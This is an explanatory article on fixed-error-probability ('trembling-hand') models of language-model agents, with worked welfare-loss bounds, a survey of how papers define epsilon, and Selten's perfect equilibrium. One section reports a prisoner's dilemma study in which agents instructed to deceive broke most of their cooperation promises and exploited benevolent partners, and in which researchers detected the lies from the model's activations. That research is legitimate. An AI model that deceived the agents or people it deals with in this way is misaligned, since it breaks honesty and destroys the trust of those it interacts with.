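# AI agents as trembling-hand deviators: the fixed error probability and its use in welfare analysis

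## What it means for an agent to err with a fixed probability

In the constant-error model, an agent takes the best available action most of the time, but at every decision it has the same small probability, usually written ε, of taking another. A single departure from the best or intended action is called a tremble, a term that goes back to the game theorist Reinhard Selten, who in 1975 analysed games in which players' hands may shake as they choose. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) credits the economists Harless and Camerer with the first constant-error model of choice, in 1994. More recently, a few researchers have applied the idea to language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, decides which page to open, what to bid or which product to buy. One reason to do so is to estimate how much value people could lose when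 such programs make mistakes on their behalf.

### Decisions, policies and welfare

Suppose a firm has an agent that buys its supplies. The firm needs 200 boxes of disposable gloves within ten days, and having them in time is worth $3,000. Three suppliers have sent quotes. Alder charges $9.50 a box plus $100 for shipping, for a total of $2,000. Birch charges $10.75 a box plus $50, for a total of $2,200. Cedar is the cheapest at $9 a box plus $100, for a total of $1,900, but it needs fourteen days, by which time the firm will have cancelled the order and paid nothing. The three choices are therefore worth 10, 8 and 0 to the firm, in hundreds of dollars. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives language-model agents a task of this form, in which the correct supplier is the one with the lowest landed cost (quantity times unit price, plus shipping) among those that can deliver in time.

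Placing the order is a decision, meaning a situation, written h, in which the agent must pick one of the available actions. The situation includes whatever the agent has seen so far. A policy specifies, for every situation the agent might meet, either one action or a probability for each available action. The value of an action is what the agent can expect from taking it, including later consequences, and the optimal action is the one with the highest value. Here, the optimal action is to order from Alder.

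When there are other agents, the value of an action may depend on what they do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which translates between the terms of game theory and machine learning, defines a best response as a policy that maximises an agent's own payoff while everyone else's policy stays fixed. If another firm's agent has just emptied Alder's warehouse, the best response is to buy from Birch.

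Social welfare is usually defined as the sum of all the players' payoffs. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) uses this definition and calls a combination of actions welfare-maximising if no other combination has a larger sum. Welfare could instead be defined as, for example, the payoff of the worst-off player, but sums are much easier to work with when errors are random. The expected welfare loss is the welfare of the best outcome minus the average welfare of the outcomes that the erring agents produce. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) uses this kind of difference for an auction that assigns requests to language models. It takes the expected welfare of the seller who would be best without errors and subtracts that of the seller the auction picks when the parties misjudge. If the glove order affects only the firm, the loss is 2 when the agent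 picks Birch and 10 when it picks Cedar.

### The model

Write a* for the optimal action in situation h. In the constant-error model the agent's policy is:

- a* with probability 1 − ε;
- any other action a with probability ε · q(a | h).

Here q is the error distribution, which gives the probability of each wrong action when the agent trembles. These probabilities sum to one over the wrong actions. The model is a constant-error model because ε does not depend on h. The agent is as likely to err on an order for one stapler as on the order for gloves, and no more likely to err after a mistake than after a long run of good choices. The error distribution may still vary with the situation.

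The error is in what the agent does, not in what happens afterwards. If the agent orders from Alder and Alder loses the parcel, the loss is noise in the environment, and a modeller would include it in the value of the action. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) insist on this distinction in *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning*, which studies robots and other planners that may issue an instruction they did not intend. Their model is less restrictive than the constant-error model because the chance of a slip can depend on the situation and the intended action. For example, a robot that intends to do nothing never slips.

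Much of game theory uses ε for an amount of payoff, which is easily confused with a probability of error. In what Garrido-Merchán and most textbooks call an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent could gain more than ε, measured in dollars or points, by changing its policy alone. An agent that always buys from Birch is within 2 of the optimal payoff, though it never makes the right choice. An agent that buys from Alder nine times in ten and otherwise from Cedar is usually right, but occasionally loses 10. *Computational Models of Human Decision-Making with Application to the Internet of Everything* (2020) instead uses "ε-Nash" for a rule in which players follow an equilibrium with probability 1 − ε and otherwise pick at random among the remaining actions. In the auction paper, ε is random noise in the scores that the buyer and sellers use to judge whether the buyer will accept. Below, ε is the probability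 of a tremble at one decision unless stated otherwise.

### One decision worked through

Let v(a) be the value of action a. The agent loses nothing when it acts optimally, and v(a*) − v(a) when it takes a instead, so its expected loss at one decision is

L = ε × Σ q(a | h) [v(a*) − v(a)],

where the sum runs over the wrong actions. Put ε = 0.1 and the three suppliers into this. If the agent is equally likely to land on either wrong supplier, the average mistake costs (2 + 10)/2 = 6 and the expected loss is 0.6, or $60 an order. If its mistakes are the worst possible, every tremble goes to Cedar and the expected loss is 1.0, or $100.

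Other conventions distribute the errors differently. In the simplest tremble model, as *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* presents it, a decision-maker who errs picks among all the options with equal probability, including the best one. A third of the "errors" then select the best option, so the expected loss drops to 0.4. Yu and colleagues specify the probability of each action. In their example, an agent takes the intended action with probability 0.9 and two others with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. If the likelier mistake is Cedar, the expected loss is 0.68.

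| What happens when the agent errs (ε = 0.1) | Chance of Birch | Chance of Cedar | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always takes the second-best action | 0.10 | 0 | 0.2 |
| It picks evenly among all three suppliers | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.4 |
| It picks evenly between the two wrong ones | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| It follows a stated, uneven distribution | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| It always takes the worst action | 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

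So an error probability of 0.1 is compatible with a fivefold range of losses. The top of the range gives the basic bound. Let D be the largest loss that any available action could cause, here 10. No term in square brackets exceeds D, and the probabilities q add up to one, so their weighted average cannot exceed D either. Hence

L ≤ ε × D.

The bound holds whatever the error distribution, provided D is finite. Nobody can tighten it without knowing that distribution, because an agent that always errs towards the worst action attains it exactly. D depends on every action the agent is able to take, including those it would hardly ever take. If the agent could also order 20,000 boxes by adding two zeros, D would be far above 10. The firm can lower the bound by restricting what the agent can do. Removing Cedar from the list of approved suppliers reduces D from 10 to 2 and the bound from 1.0 to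 0.2, although the agent is no more careful than before.

### What a definition has to fix

The table shows why a modeller should state the error distribution. With only two actions, the distribution is already settled, because an error can only mean playing the other action. For example, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had language-model agents play a repeated game of cooperation and defection and flipped each intended move with probability 0.1. A modeller can also specify which wrong action a player takes. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) does this in one variant, where a player who trembles always prepares the same action and carries it out only after one particular signal.

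When errors are spread over all the options, a fixed lapse rate gives a higher chance of a wrong action as the number of options grows. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses this convention to fit a "lapse rate" ε to the choices of three language models in economic games. (This ε covers only choices that ignore the value of the actions. A separate part of the model handles mistakes that still lean towards the better actions.) A lapse rate of 0.1 means a 5% chance of a wrong action from a lapse when there are two options, 6.7% when there are three and 9.9% when there are a hundred. One therefore cannot use a figure from one convention in the other without converting it.

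The error probability ε can be either the exact probability of a tremble or only an upper limit on it. In the experiment with flipped moves it is exact, since the experimenters imposed it. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on markets of language-model agents, requires only that an agent depart from the best response with probability at most ε, and does not specify which action it takes instead. The upper bound on loss, L ≤ ε × D, holds in both cases, but an exact ε also gives a lower bound. An agent that buys from the wrong supplier exactly one time in ten loses at least 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on average, whereas an agent that errs at most one time in ten might lose nothing.

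Whether trembles are independent matters once an agent makes more than one decision. Abels and colleagues assume that the chance of a lapse depends neither on what the actions are worth nor on what happened before, and the coordination paper makes trembles independent across both rounds and players. Suppose the firm's agent places ten orders at ε = 0.1. If the trembles are independent, it gets all ten right with probability 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35%. If they come from a single misunderstanding of how suppliers count delivery days, which affects either the whole batch or none of it, the agent gets all ten right with probability 90% and all ten wrong with probability 10%. The average number of mistakes is one in both cases, so the average loss is the same if each mistake causes the same loss. The difference still matters a good deal to a firm that could survive one late delivery but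 not ten. The same distinction applies to mistakes across ten firms whose agents run on one language model.

The remaining choice, what "optimal" refers to, is the most likely to cause trouble in welfare analysis. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026) reports a case in which the language model Claude Sonnet 5 had to buy a product under $140 with at least a year's warranty and, among those that qualified, to put quality first. Of the two items that qualified, the model bought the one at $91 with a quality score of 82 instead of the one at $108 with a score of 96. The purchase was within the agent's authority, and the order and payment went through, but it was an error because the user had asked for quality. If the user had asked for the lowest price, the same purchase would have been optimal. The optimal purchase for the marketplace may be different again if it earns more on some products than on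 others.

Experimenters who impose trembles often measure them from the action the agent intended, which may be a poor choice. The chance that the agent carries out its plan is then 1 − ε, which may be well above the chance that it takes the best action.

An agent's errors can raise social welfare even when they always hurt its own firm. Suppose a second firm also wants gloves, and Alder has stock for only one order. The second firm would get 10 from Alder but only 3 from Birch, and the first firm's agent orders first. Without errors, the agent chooses Alder and the two firms together get 10 + 3 = 13, although 8 + 10 = 18 was possible. A tremble towards Birch raises the total to 18, and a tremble towards Cedar lowers it to 10. With ε = 0.1 split evenly between these two trembles, average welfare is 0.9 × 13 + 0.05 × 18 + 0.05 × 10 = 13.1, slightly more than without errors. The expected welfare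 loss is 18 − 13.1 = 4.9. It arises because the agent serves its own firm, and the trembles on balance reduce it slightly. The bound ε × D still limits what the first firm loses through its agent's mistakes, but it limits the loss of social welfare only if "optimal" means optimal for social welfare.

### Why modellers want a single number

ε is appealing partly because anyone can estimate it by counting errors, provided the correct action is known. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave shopping agents sets of products with exactly one correct choice and recorded how often the agents missed it. GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest of otherwise identical items about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. If the true error probability is 0.1 and the trials are independent, the standard error of such an estimate is about 4 percentage points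 after 50 trials and a little over 1 after 500. To estimate the error distribution as well, the experimenter must also record which wrong product the agent bought.

A measured error rate also depends on the setting. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) ran agents from five model families through simulated online shops and measured the share of purchases that were best for the user. The share was 78.6% in neutral shops and 17.3% when the same shops, with the same products and requests, used sponsored listings, late-appearing fees and similar devices to steer the buyer. If every other purchase counts as an error, the same agents had an error probability of about 21% in the first setting and 83% in the second.

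A constant ε is also easy to handle in a proof. The bound on average loss is proportional to ε, so halving ε halves the bound. To guarantee an average loss of at most 0.5 per order when D = 10, a firm needs an agent with ε no higher than 0.05. Alternatives such as quantal response, in which mistakes that cause larger losses are less likely, require the modeller to know the value of every action before computing the probability of any mistake. The constant-error model requires only the error probability and the largest possible loss.

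## How the model has been defined for language-model agents

Guo's thesis gives the language model GPT-4 an ε of 0.157, where ε is a probability of choosing wrongly. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives the same model an ε of 0.15, but there ε is an amount of payoff. Other papers on AI agents use ε for the rate at which experimenters scramble an agent's moves, or for the size of an error in a price offer. Anyone using a published ε in the bound ε × D therefore has to check what it stands for.

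| Model | Guo's thesis: probability of a wrong choice (95% interval) | Guo and colleagues: gap in payoff (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.157 (0.131–0.184) | 0.15 (0.12–0.18) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.127 (0.103–0.152) | 0.14 (0.11–0.17) |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.207 (0.178–0.238) | 0.22 (0.18–0.26) |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.220 (0.191–0.251) | not tested |

All four models date from 2024 or earlier and newer ones have long since replaced them, so the figures are out of date, but the definitions behind the figures are still in use.

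### An error probability within a limited horizon

The thesis first limits how far ahead an agent can see. The effective lookahead, k*, is the number of steps ahead that the agent evaluates correctly. An agent is then (k*, ε)-rational if:

1. it correctly evaluates everything that can happen within k* steps;
2. it may depart from optimal play where a decision requires looking further than that;
3. among the strategies it can assess within k* steps, it departs from the best response with probability at most ε.

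An example is tic-tac-toe with k* = 2, where the agent's move counts as one step and the opponent's reply as the next. The agent must look one step ahead to see a winning square, and two steps ahead to see that the opponent will win next turn unless the agent blocks. Condition 3 covers both cases, so the agent misses the block with probability at most ε. Setting up two threats at once requires looking further ahead, and the definition does not limit the agent's errors at that depth.

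This model puts a constant upper limit, ε, on the error probability, and only for decisions within the horizon. With ε = 0.157 and a horizon of two steps, an agent that needs more than two steps for a fifth of its decisions could have an overall error probability as high as 0.8 × 0.157 + 0.2 = 0.33. According to the thesis, GPT-4 solves only 53.4% of complete-information games, in which nothing is hidden from the players. Since its error rate within two steps is 15.7%, this suggests that most of GPT-4's failures in such games occur beyond the horizon.

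Conditions 1 and 3 are hard to reconcile, because an agent that evaluates both options correctly knows which is better and has no obvious reason to choose the other. One answer, from Selten, is that the agent knows the right move but slips in carrying it out. A language model could slip because it usually picks each word partly at random, or because it names a different move from the one its reasoning reached. On this reading the definition is coherent, and ε measures only errors of execution. However, the thesis elsewhere describes errors within the horizon as failures to make a simple comparison when the agent has the information to make it. Those are errors of evaluation, which condition 1 rules out. The estimates can't be used to tell the two kinds of error apart, because they are based on the agents' moves and not on the reasons for them.

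It matters which reading is right because slips are independent of each other, whereas an agent that misjudges a position will probably misjudge it again, and so will other agents that run on the same model. The simplest repair is to drop condition 1 and let k* mark the horizon within which condition 3 holds. The definition then doesn't depend on why the agent errs.

### What the thesis's estimates measure

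Guo estimated ε with *GTBench* (2024), a collection of ten games for testing language models. They range, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists them, from tic-tac-toe, Connect-4 and Nim to Kuhn poker, a blind auction and a negotiation. The thesis uses 500 game instances and sets k* to 2. Among the games that need no more than two steps of lookahead, it takes the share in which the model departed from the optimal strategy. The intervals come from resampling the results 10,000 times. (The totals also include a small allowance, at most 0.031, for preferences that shift with the wording of the prompt.)

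This procedure counts games, but the thesis treats the result as a rate per action, so that "roughly one in six" of GPT-4's actions may be wrong. A game usually contains several decisions. If an agent makes five independent decisions per game and errs at least once in 15.7% of games, its error probability per decision is 3.4%. Using 0.157 for every decision would then give a valid bound on the loss, but one more than four times as large as necessary. The published intervals also make it unclear whether the unit is a game or an action. For GPT-4, scoring 500 independent games as right or wrong would give an interval of about 0.125 to 0.189, which is wider than the published one.

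Several of the games have no single correct move. In Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards, good play requires bluffing at random with the right frequency, so one cannot call any particular bluff an error. In a negotiation, the best offer depends on the other side. Counting departures from "the optimal strategy" in such games requires a convention, and a different convention would give a different ε. *GTBench* found that the models of the time failed in deterministic games with complete information but were competitive in games with an element of chance.

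The definition makes ε the maximum error probability, but the thesis sets this maximum at the point estimate, writing ε ≤ 0.157 for GPT-4. The upper end of its own interval, 0.184, would be a more careful choice.

Current models err much less often in games of this kind. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark built mainly on betting games, reports that OpenAI's gpt-6-astra had zero regret in 99.1% of the decisions for which the researchers could compute the best move. Zero regret means that no other move would have earned more, so the error probability was 0.9% per decision. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), the strongest group of models plays tic-tac-toe and Nim almost optimally. An estimate of ε therefore needs to specify the model, the date and the games.

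### A gap in payoff below which choices become unreliable

Guo and colleagues study how six agents sort themselves into groups. Two agents run on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B, and the agents' scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic differ slightly. The value of a group is the average of its members' best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination penalty that grows with the group's size. The members share this value equally. An agent has ε-rational preferences if it prefers group S to group T whenever its share in S exceeds its share in T by more than ε.

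Under this definition, GPT-4 with an ε of 0.15 can err on every close comparison, provided it never errs on a wide one. An ε of 0.15 therefore does not mean that it errs 15% of the time. Its overall error rate depends on how many of the comparisons it faces are close, which is determined by the groups on offer rather than by the model.

To estimate ε, the researchers computed an agent's share in many pairs of groups, asked the model which group it preferred, and looked for the gap above which it chose the worse group less than half the time. An agent choosing at random would pick the worse group half the time, so the estimate marks the gap at which the model starts to do better than chance, whereas the definition allows no mistakes at all above ε. The paper also connects ε to quantal response through a rule under which an agent facing a gap of exactly ε still picks the worse group 27% of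 the time. An agent that follows this rule does better than chance at every gap, however small, so the estimation procedure would assign it an ε of about zero.

The groups that formed do not fit the definition either. By the paper's formula and skill scores, each of the six agents would get at least 0.51 alone, while no member of a group of two or more would get more than about 0.19. This difference is larger than any of the estimated values of ε, so agents with ε-rational preferences would all have left their groups, but the groups in the experiment had 2.1 members on average. A likely reason is that the prompt asked the agents to assess the coordination cost themselves, and they may have judged it to be much lower than the formula's value. If so, they were pursuing a different payoff from the one the researchers used to measure ε.

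### Two bounds on stability

A division into groups is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another group or be alone. Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes under each of six conditions. In every round, each agent considered whether to stay or move, and agents moved one at a time. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. When the agents simply stated a preference, 41.8% of episodes ended in a stable division. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%. A prompt that led them through the members' skills, the gaps between those skills, the likely value of each group and its coordination cost raised it to 73.2%. With random assignment, the figure was 28.3%.

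The researchers tested stability by asking the agents three times, for each alternative, whether they would prefer to move, and taking the majority answer. A division therefore counted as stable if the agents said they were content with it, whether or not it served them well. By the paper's formula, none of the groups served them well.

The paper's bound on stability rests on how consistently an agent answers. Let p be the probability that an agent gives the same answer when asked again about a close comparison, meaning one with a gap below 2ε, and let r be the same probability for easier comparisons. If K of the M decisions are close and all decisions are independent, then

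P(stable) ≥ p^K × r^(M − K) × γ,

where γ is the chance that agents who answer consistently end up in a stable division. With the most elaborate prompt, p was 0.86 and r was 0.98. The researchers put K at about 5, M at about 15 and γ at about 0.90, which gives 0.86^5 × 0.98^10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.35. The payoff gap ε matters here mainly because it decides which comparisons count as close.

The observed 73.2% is well above the lower bound of 35%, but this is a weak test. The value of γ comes from the same experiments, so the bound did not predict the result. The bound is also loose, since when agents simply stated a preference, p was 0.64 and the bound was about 8%, while the observed figure was 41.8%.

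An agent that always prefers the same bad group is perfectly consistent, and the bound is the same for it as for an agent that always prefers the best group. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more for stability than rationality does, but their data cannot separate the two. The prompts that made agents more consistent also made their preferences more accurate, and the two measures correlate above 0.99 across conditions. Stability is also a poor guide to welfare, which the researchers measured as the accuracy of the groups' answers. Agents that all ran on Claude 3 reached stability more often than the mixed set (81.2% against 73.2%), but their answers were less accurate (0.74 against 0.81).

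Guo's thesis restates the result with ε as a probability. The groups are now stable with probability at least 1 − nε − η, where n is the number of agents and η is the chance that looking k* steps ahead misses something relevant to their preferences. The term nε comes from the union bound: if each of n agents errs with probability at most ε, the chance that at least one errs is at most nε. With GPT-4's 0.157, and even if η is zero, this gives:

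| Number of agents | Guaranteed probability of stability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.06 |
| 8 | −0.26 |
| 16 | −1.51 |

The bound is negative for seven or more agents, so it guarantees nothing for groups of that size. The thesis describes a test with 4, 8 and 16 agents, which means the bound guarantees nothing for the two larger groups. It gives an overall stability rate of 73.2%. The earlier paper reports exactly this rate for six agents, along with 82.3% for four, 64.8% for eight and 57.2% for ten.

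The union bound, 1 − nε, is cautious because it does not assume that the agents err independently. If their errors were independent, the chance that none of eight agents errs would be 0.843 to the eighth power, or 26%. But the bound is too high in another respect, because it counts only one possible error per agent, and each agent makes many comparisons while the groups form. Checking a single division of six agents takes about 30 comparisons. For the bound to hold, ε must therefore be the probability that an agent errs anywhere in the process, which is larger than its error probability at one decision. The earlier paper's 0.15 cannot be used as ε because it is not a probability.

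### Trembles that experimenters impose

Tirapongprasert and colleagues do not need to estimate ε in their experiment, because their own program causes the errors. The agents run on Gemma-3-12B, a small model from Google, and play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. After an agent announces its move, the program reverses it with probability 0.1, for an average of six reversals per 60-move game. The researchers warn the agents in the prompt that either player may occasionally take an unintended action, but do not say how often.

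A player who sees a defection cannot tell whether it was deliberate. The researchers gave the agents neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions and had each pairing play 15 games with short messages between the players and 15 without. Neutral agents returned to cooperation after a mutual defection with probability 0.09 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14) without messages and 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27) with them. In one game with messages, an agent said it was defecting that round but hoped both would cooperate afterwards, and both soon did. Deceptive agents broke 84% of the promises to cooperate that they made in messages, and their partners learned to defect against them. In a second game, four agents share a resource and cannot exclude one that cheats. There, a deceptive agent playing with three benevolent ones earned more with messages (7.13 points a round) than without (3.76).

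Because the program records every reversal, the researchers know the intention behind each move. They used this to look for signs of deceit in the model's internal activations. In 1,261 rounds a deceptive agent had promised to cooperate, and in 25 of these it meant to cooperate but the program reversed its move. A classifier trained on the activations ranked every deliberate lie above every accident. The comparison depends on only 25 accidents, but it would have been impossible with an inferred ε, because an observer who sees only the moves cannot tell an accident from a lie.

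An imposed ε is the probability of departing from the move the agent intended, so it doesn't include the agent's own mistakes in choosing. Suppose an agent with two options would pick the wrong one with probability 0.157, and a program then reverses its choice with probability 0.1. The agent ends up with the wrong option if it chooses wrongly and is not reversed, or chooses correctly and is reversed. The probability of this is 0.157 × 0.9 + 0.843 × 0.1 = 0.226, which is less than the sum of the two rates because some reversals correct a mistake.

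A reversal need not hurt the agent whose move it changes. If both players mean to cooperate and one move is reversed, the agent that trembles gets 5 points in that round instead of 3, the other gets nothing, and their joint payoff falls from 6 to 5. If both mean to defect, one reversal raises the joint payoff from 2 to 5. Most of the harm in the prisoner's dilemma comes later, when the other player retaliates. *Evolving Personalities in Chaos* (2026) applies the same rule, reversing an intended move with probability ε, in a simulation of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The simulation also includes four other disturbances, including erased memories and reduced payoffs.

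### From error probability to payoff slack and back

Some research limits the size of errors but not their frequency. Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023), in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, study people who adjust their applications to pass an algorithm's threshold, for example to get a loan. In the basic model, applicants change their data just enough to pass. With what the paper calls a trembling hand, they may overshoot by up to a fixed amount γ, and every applicant may do so every time. The algorithm learns only from applicants so far above the threshold that they had no reason to change anything. To allow for trembling, it adds γ to the margin it requires, which weakens its performance guarantee only slightly.

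*NDAI Agreements* (2025) uses ε for the error in what an AI agent offers or discloses when it trades confidential information for its owner. The errors average zero but can be large. The deal may collapse if the buyer's agent offers too little, and a budget cap limits how much it can overpay. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses ε in the term "asymptotic ε-consistency", where it is a margin of approximation rather than a fixed error rate. Its agents guess their opponent's strategy and choose a best response to the guess. They come close to a true best response once they have ruled out strategies that call for different replies.

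| Work | What the symbol stands for | Does it limit how often the agent errs? | Does it limit the cost of an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo's thesis | ε: highest probability of departing from the best response within k* steps | Yes, within k* steps | No |
| Guo and colleagues | ε: gap in payoff above which the agent chooses correctly | No | Yes, to ε per choice |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | ε: probability that a program reverses the intended move | Only relative to the intention | No |
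| *NDAI Agreements* | ε: error in an offer or disclosure | No | Not by itself; the budget caps overpayment |
| Harris and colleagues | γ: largest overshoot | No | It limits the size of the overshoot |

If an agent trembles with probability ε and a tremble loses at most D, the expected payoff of its policy is within ε × D of the best policy's. The same bound holds for several agents if each one, when it does not tremble, plays a best response to what the others actually do, including their trembles. No agent can then gain more than ε × D by changing its policy alone, so the outcome is an approximate equilibrium.

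The reverse conversion needs the smallest loss instead of the largest. Slack by itself puts no limit on how often an agent errs, as the agent that always buys from Birch illustrates. But suppose every wrong action costs at least g. An agent that errs with probability ε then loses at least ε × g on average. If its slack is s, it follows that ε × g ≤ s, and hence

ε ≤ s / g.

For the gloves, g is 2, so an agent known to be within 1 of the optimum errs in at most half of its orders. When s is at least as large as g, the formula allows an error at every decision.

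In the coalition experiment, GPT-4's ε of 0.15 is well above the smallest difference between an agent's possible shares, which Guo and colleagues put at about 0.08. Their scores imply even smaller differences. The first GPT-4 agent would get only about 0.003 more by pairing with the first Claude agent than with the other GPT-4 agent, so it could choose the worse of these two partners every time and still have ε-rational preferences.

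## Trembling-hand equilibrium and how it differs from a fixed error rate

Selten introduced trembles to solve a problem with Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. He gave every possible mistake a positive probability and let these probabilities go to zero. The constant-error model keeps the probability fixed, so results about Selten's equilibrium don't necessarily apply to agents that err 10% of the time.

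### Selten's construction

Suppose a buyer can ask a supplier for a discount. If the buyer doesn't ask, it gets 3 and the supplier gets 7. If it asks and the supplier agrees, each gets 5, and if the supplier breaks off the deal, both get nothing. In one Nash equilibrium, the buyer doesn't ask because the supplier would break off the deal. This threat isn't credible, because a supplier that received the request would prefer 5 to 0. But the threat doesn't lower the supplier's payoff in this equilibrium, because the buyer never asks.

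Selten first dealt with such cases in 1965, by requiring equilibrium play in every subgame, which is a part of a game that forms a game of its own. In his 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he conceded that this didn't remove every difficulty with unreached parts of a game. He renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and gave a new definition of a perfect equilibrium. As Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, state it, the definition has three steps:

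1. Give every action a minimum probability above zero, so that no player can avoid any action entirely. This is a perturbed game.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game.
3. Repeat this with smaller and smaller minimums that all go to zero. A combination of strategies is perfect if it is the limit of these equilibria for at least one such sequence of perturbed games.

Suppose the buyer in the discount game must ask at least 1% of the time. A supplier that plans to break off the deal then loses 5 whenever the buyer asks, so it agrees as often as the rules allow. Because the buyer can now expect almost 5 from asking, it asks. The same happens at any smaller minimum, so the equilibrium in which the supplier threatens to break off the deal isn't trembling-hand perfect.

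The words "at least one" let the theorist set different minimums for different actions and shrink them at different speeds. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) makes the simplest choice, the same minimum for every action at every decision. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) gives an algorithm that works through a succession of perturbed games, each with its own level of perturbation.

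Selten also had to decide what counts as one mistake. The normal form, the usual way to write a game as a table, lists each player's complete plans, so a mistake there replaces one whole plan with another. Suppose a supplier first quotes a price and later ships the goods. "Wrong price, right shipment" and "wrong price, wrong shipment" are both unintended plans, and a theorist could give each a probability of 0.01. A buyer who sees a wrong price would then expect a wrong shipment with probability 0.5.

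Selten considered the normal form inadequate for studying perfection and introduced the "agent normal form". In it, a separate agent acts for the player at each information set, which is a situation the player can distinguish from others. These agents are theoretical constructs, not software. All of a player's agents have the same payoffs, but each trembles independently. If each errs with probability 0.01, a wrong price followed by a right shipment has probability 0.0099, and two mistakes in a row have probability 0.0001. A buyer who sees a wrong price therefore still expects a right shipment with probability 99%. Selten used the agent normal form to prove that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, provided no player forgets what it knew or did.

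A strategy is weakly dominated if another strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that perfect equilibria of the normal form never use such strategies, but perfect equilibria that treat each decision separately sometimes do. For example, suppose a player can either leave a job to a partner, who succeeds unless the partner trembles, or take it on and then do it right or wrong. Leaving it to the partner is weakly dominated, because taking the job on and doing it right always succeeds. But a player who thinks its own later tremble is more likely than the partner's will leave the job to the partner, however unlikely both trembles are. Quasi-perfect equilibrium, which Eric van Damme proposed in 1984, avoids this because players consider only their opponents' future trembles, not their own.

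When error rates are fixed, an agent that fails at the job 10% of the time should leave it to a partner that fails 5% of the time, even though that choice looks odd.

### A game with three equilibria

Garrido-Merchán illustrates trembling-hand perfection with a small game. One player chooses the row, a or b, and the other chooses the column, c or d. Both get 1 unless they play (a, d), in which case both get 0.

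| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The game has three equilibria in which neither player randomises: (a, c), (b, c) and (b, d). Both players get 1, the highest payoff in the game, at each. But Garrido-Merchán shows that only (b, c) is perfect. At (a, c), if the column player plays d with probability 0.01, the row player gets 0.99 from a and 1 from b, so it prefers b. The same is true for any smaller positive probability. At (b, d), the column player likewise prefers c if the row player might play a by mistake. At (b, c), neither player can lose from the other's mistake.

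Now suppose each player trembles independently with a fixed error probability of ε = 0.1. Their maximum combined payoff is 2, and they lose all of it at (a, d) and none of it at any other outcome. The expected welfare loss is therefore twice the probability of (a, d).

| Intended actions | Mistakes that lead to (a, d) | Chance of (a, d) | Expected welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b, c) | Both players tremble | ε² = 0.01 | 0.02 |
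| (a, c) | Only the column player trembles | ε(1 − ε) = 0.09 | 0.18 |
| (b, d) | Only the row player trembles | ε(1 − ε) = 0.09 | 0.18 |

When ε is 0.1, the loss at the perfect equilibrium is 0.02, a ninth of the 0.18 loss at the other two equilibria, because a loss at the perfect equilibrium takes two simultaneous mistakes. Halving ε to 0.05 cuts the loss at the perfect equilibrium to a quarter, or 0.005, but only about halves the loss at the other two, to 0.095.

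This result depends on the game's payoffs, because the definition of perfection doesn't involve welfare. In the earlier experiment's prisoner's dilemma, played once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium and therefore perfect, although it gives the players 2 points together instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation. In the present game, raising both players' payoffs at (a, c) from 1 to 1.01 reverses the result. When the column player reliably chooses c, the row player now strictly prefers a, so (b, c) is no longer an equilibrium and (a, c) is the only perfect one. But with ε = 0.1, intending (a, c) loses 0.184 of the possible 2.02, while intending (b, c) loses 0.038.

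The reason is that vanishing trembles can only break ties. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) describes perfect equilibrium by giving each player a ranked list of beliefs about what the others will do. A lower-ranked belief matters only if the higher ones leave two actions exactly equal. In the original game, a row player who expects c is indifferent between a and b, so the remote possibility of d makes b the better choice. With a payoff of 1.01 at (a, c), there is no tie for that possibility to break. A fixed error rate can still change the choice, because the row player does better with b as soon as the column player plays d more than about 1% of the time.

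### Players who adjust and players who don't

In Selten's perturbed games, the players know about the trembles and respond to them. Constant-error models often leave out this response and assume that agents keep intending the same actions, which can greatly change the estimated welfare loss. In the original game with ε = 0.1, a row player at (a, c) has an expected payoff of 0.91 if it keeps intending a and 0.99 if it intends b. If it knows the error rate, it will switch to b, and the welfare loss falls from 0.18 to 0.02.

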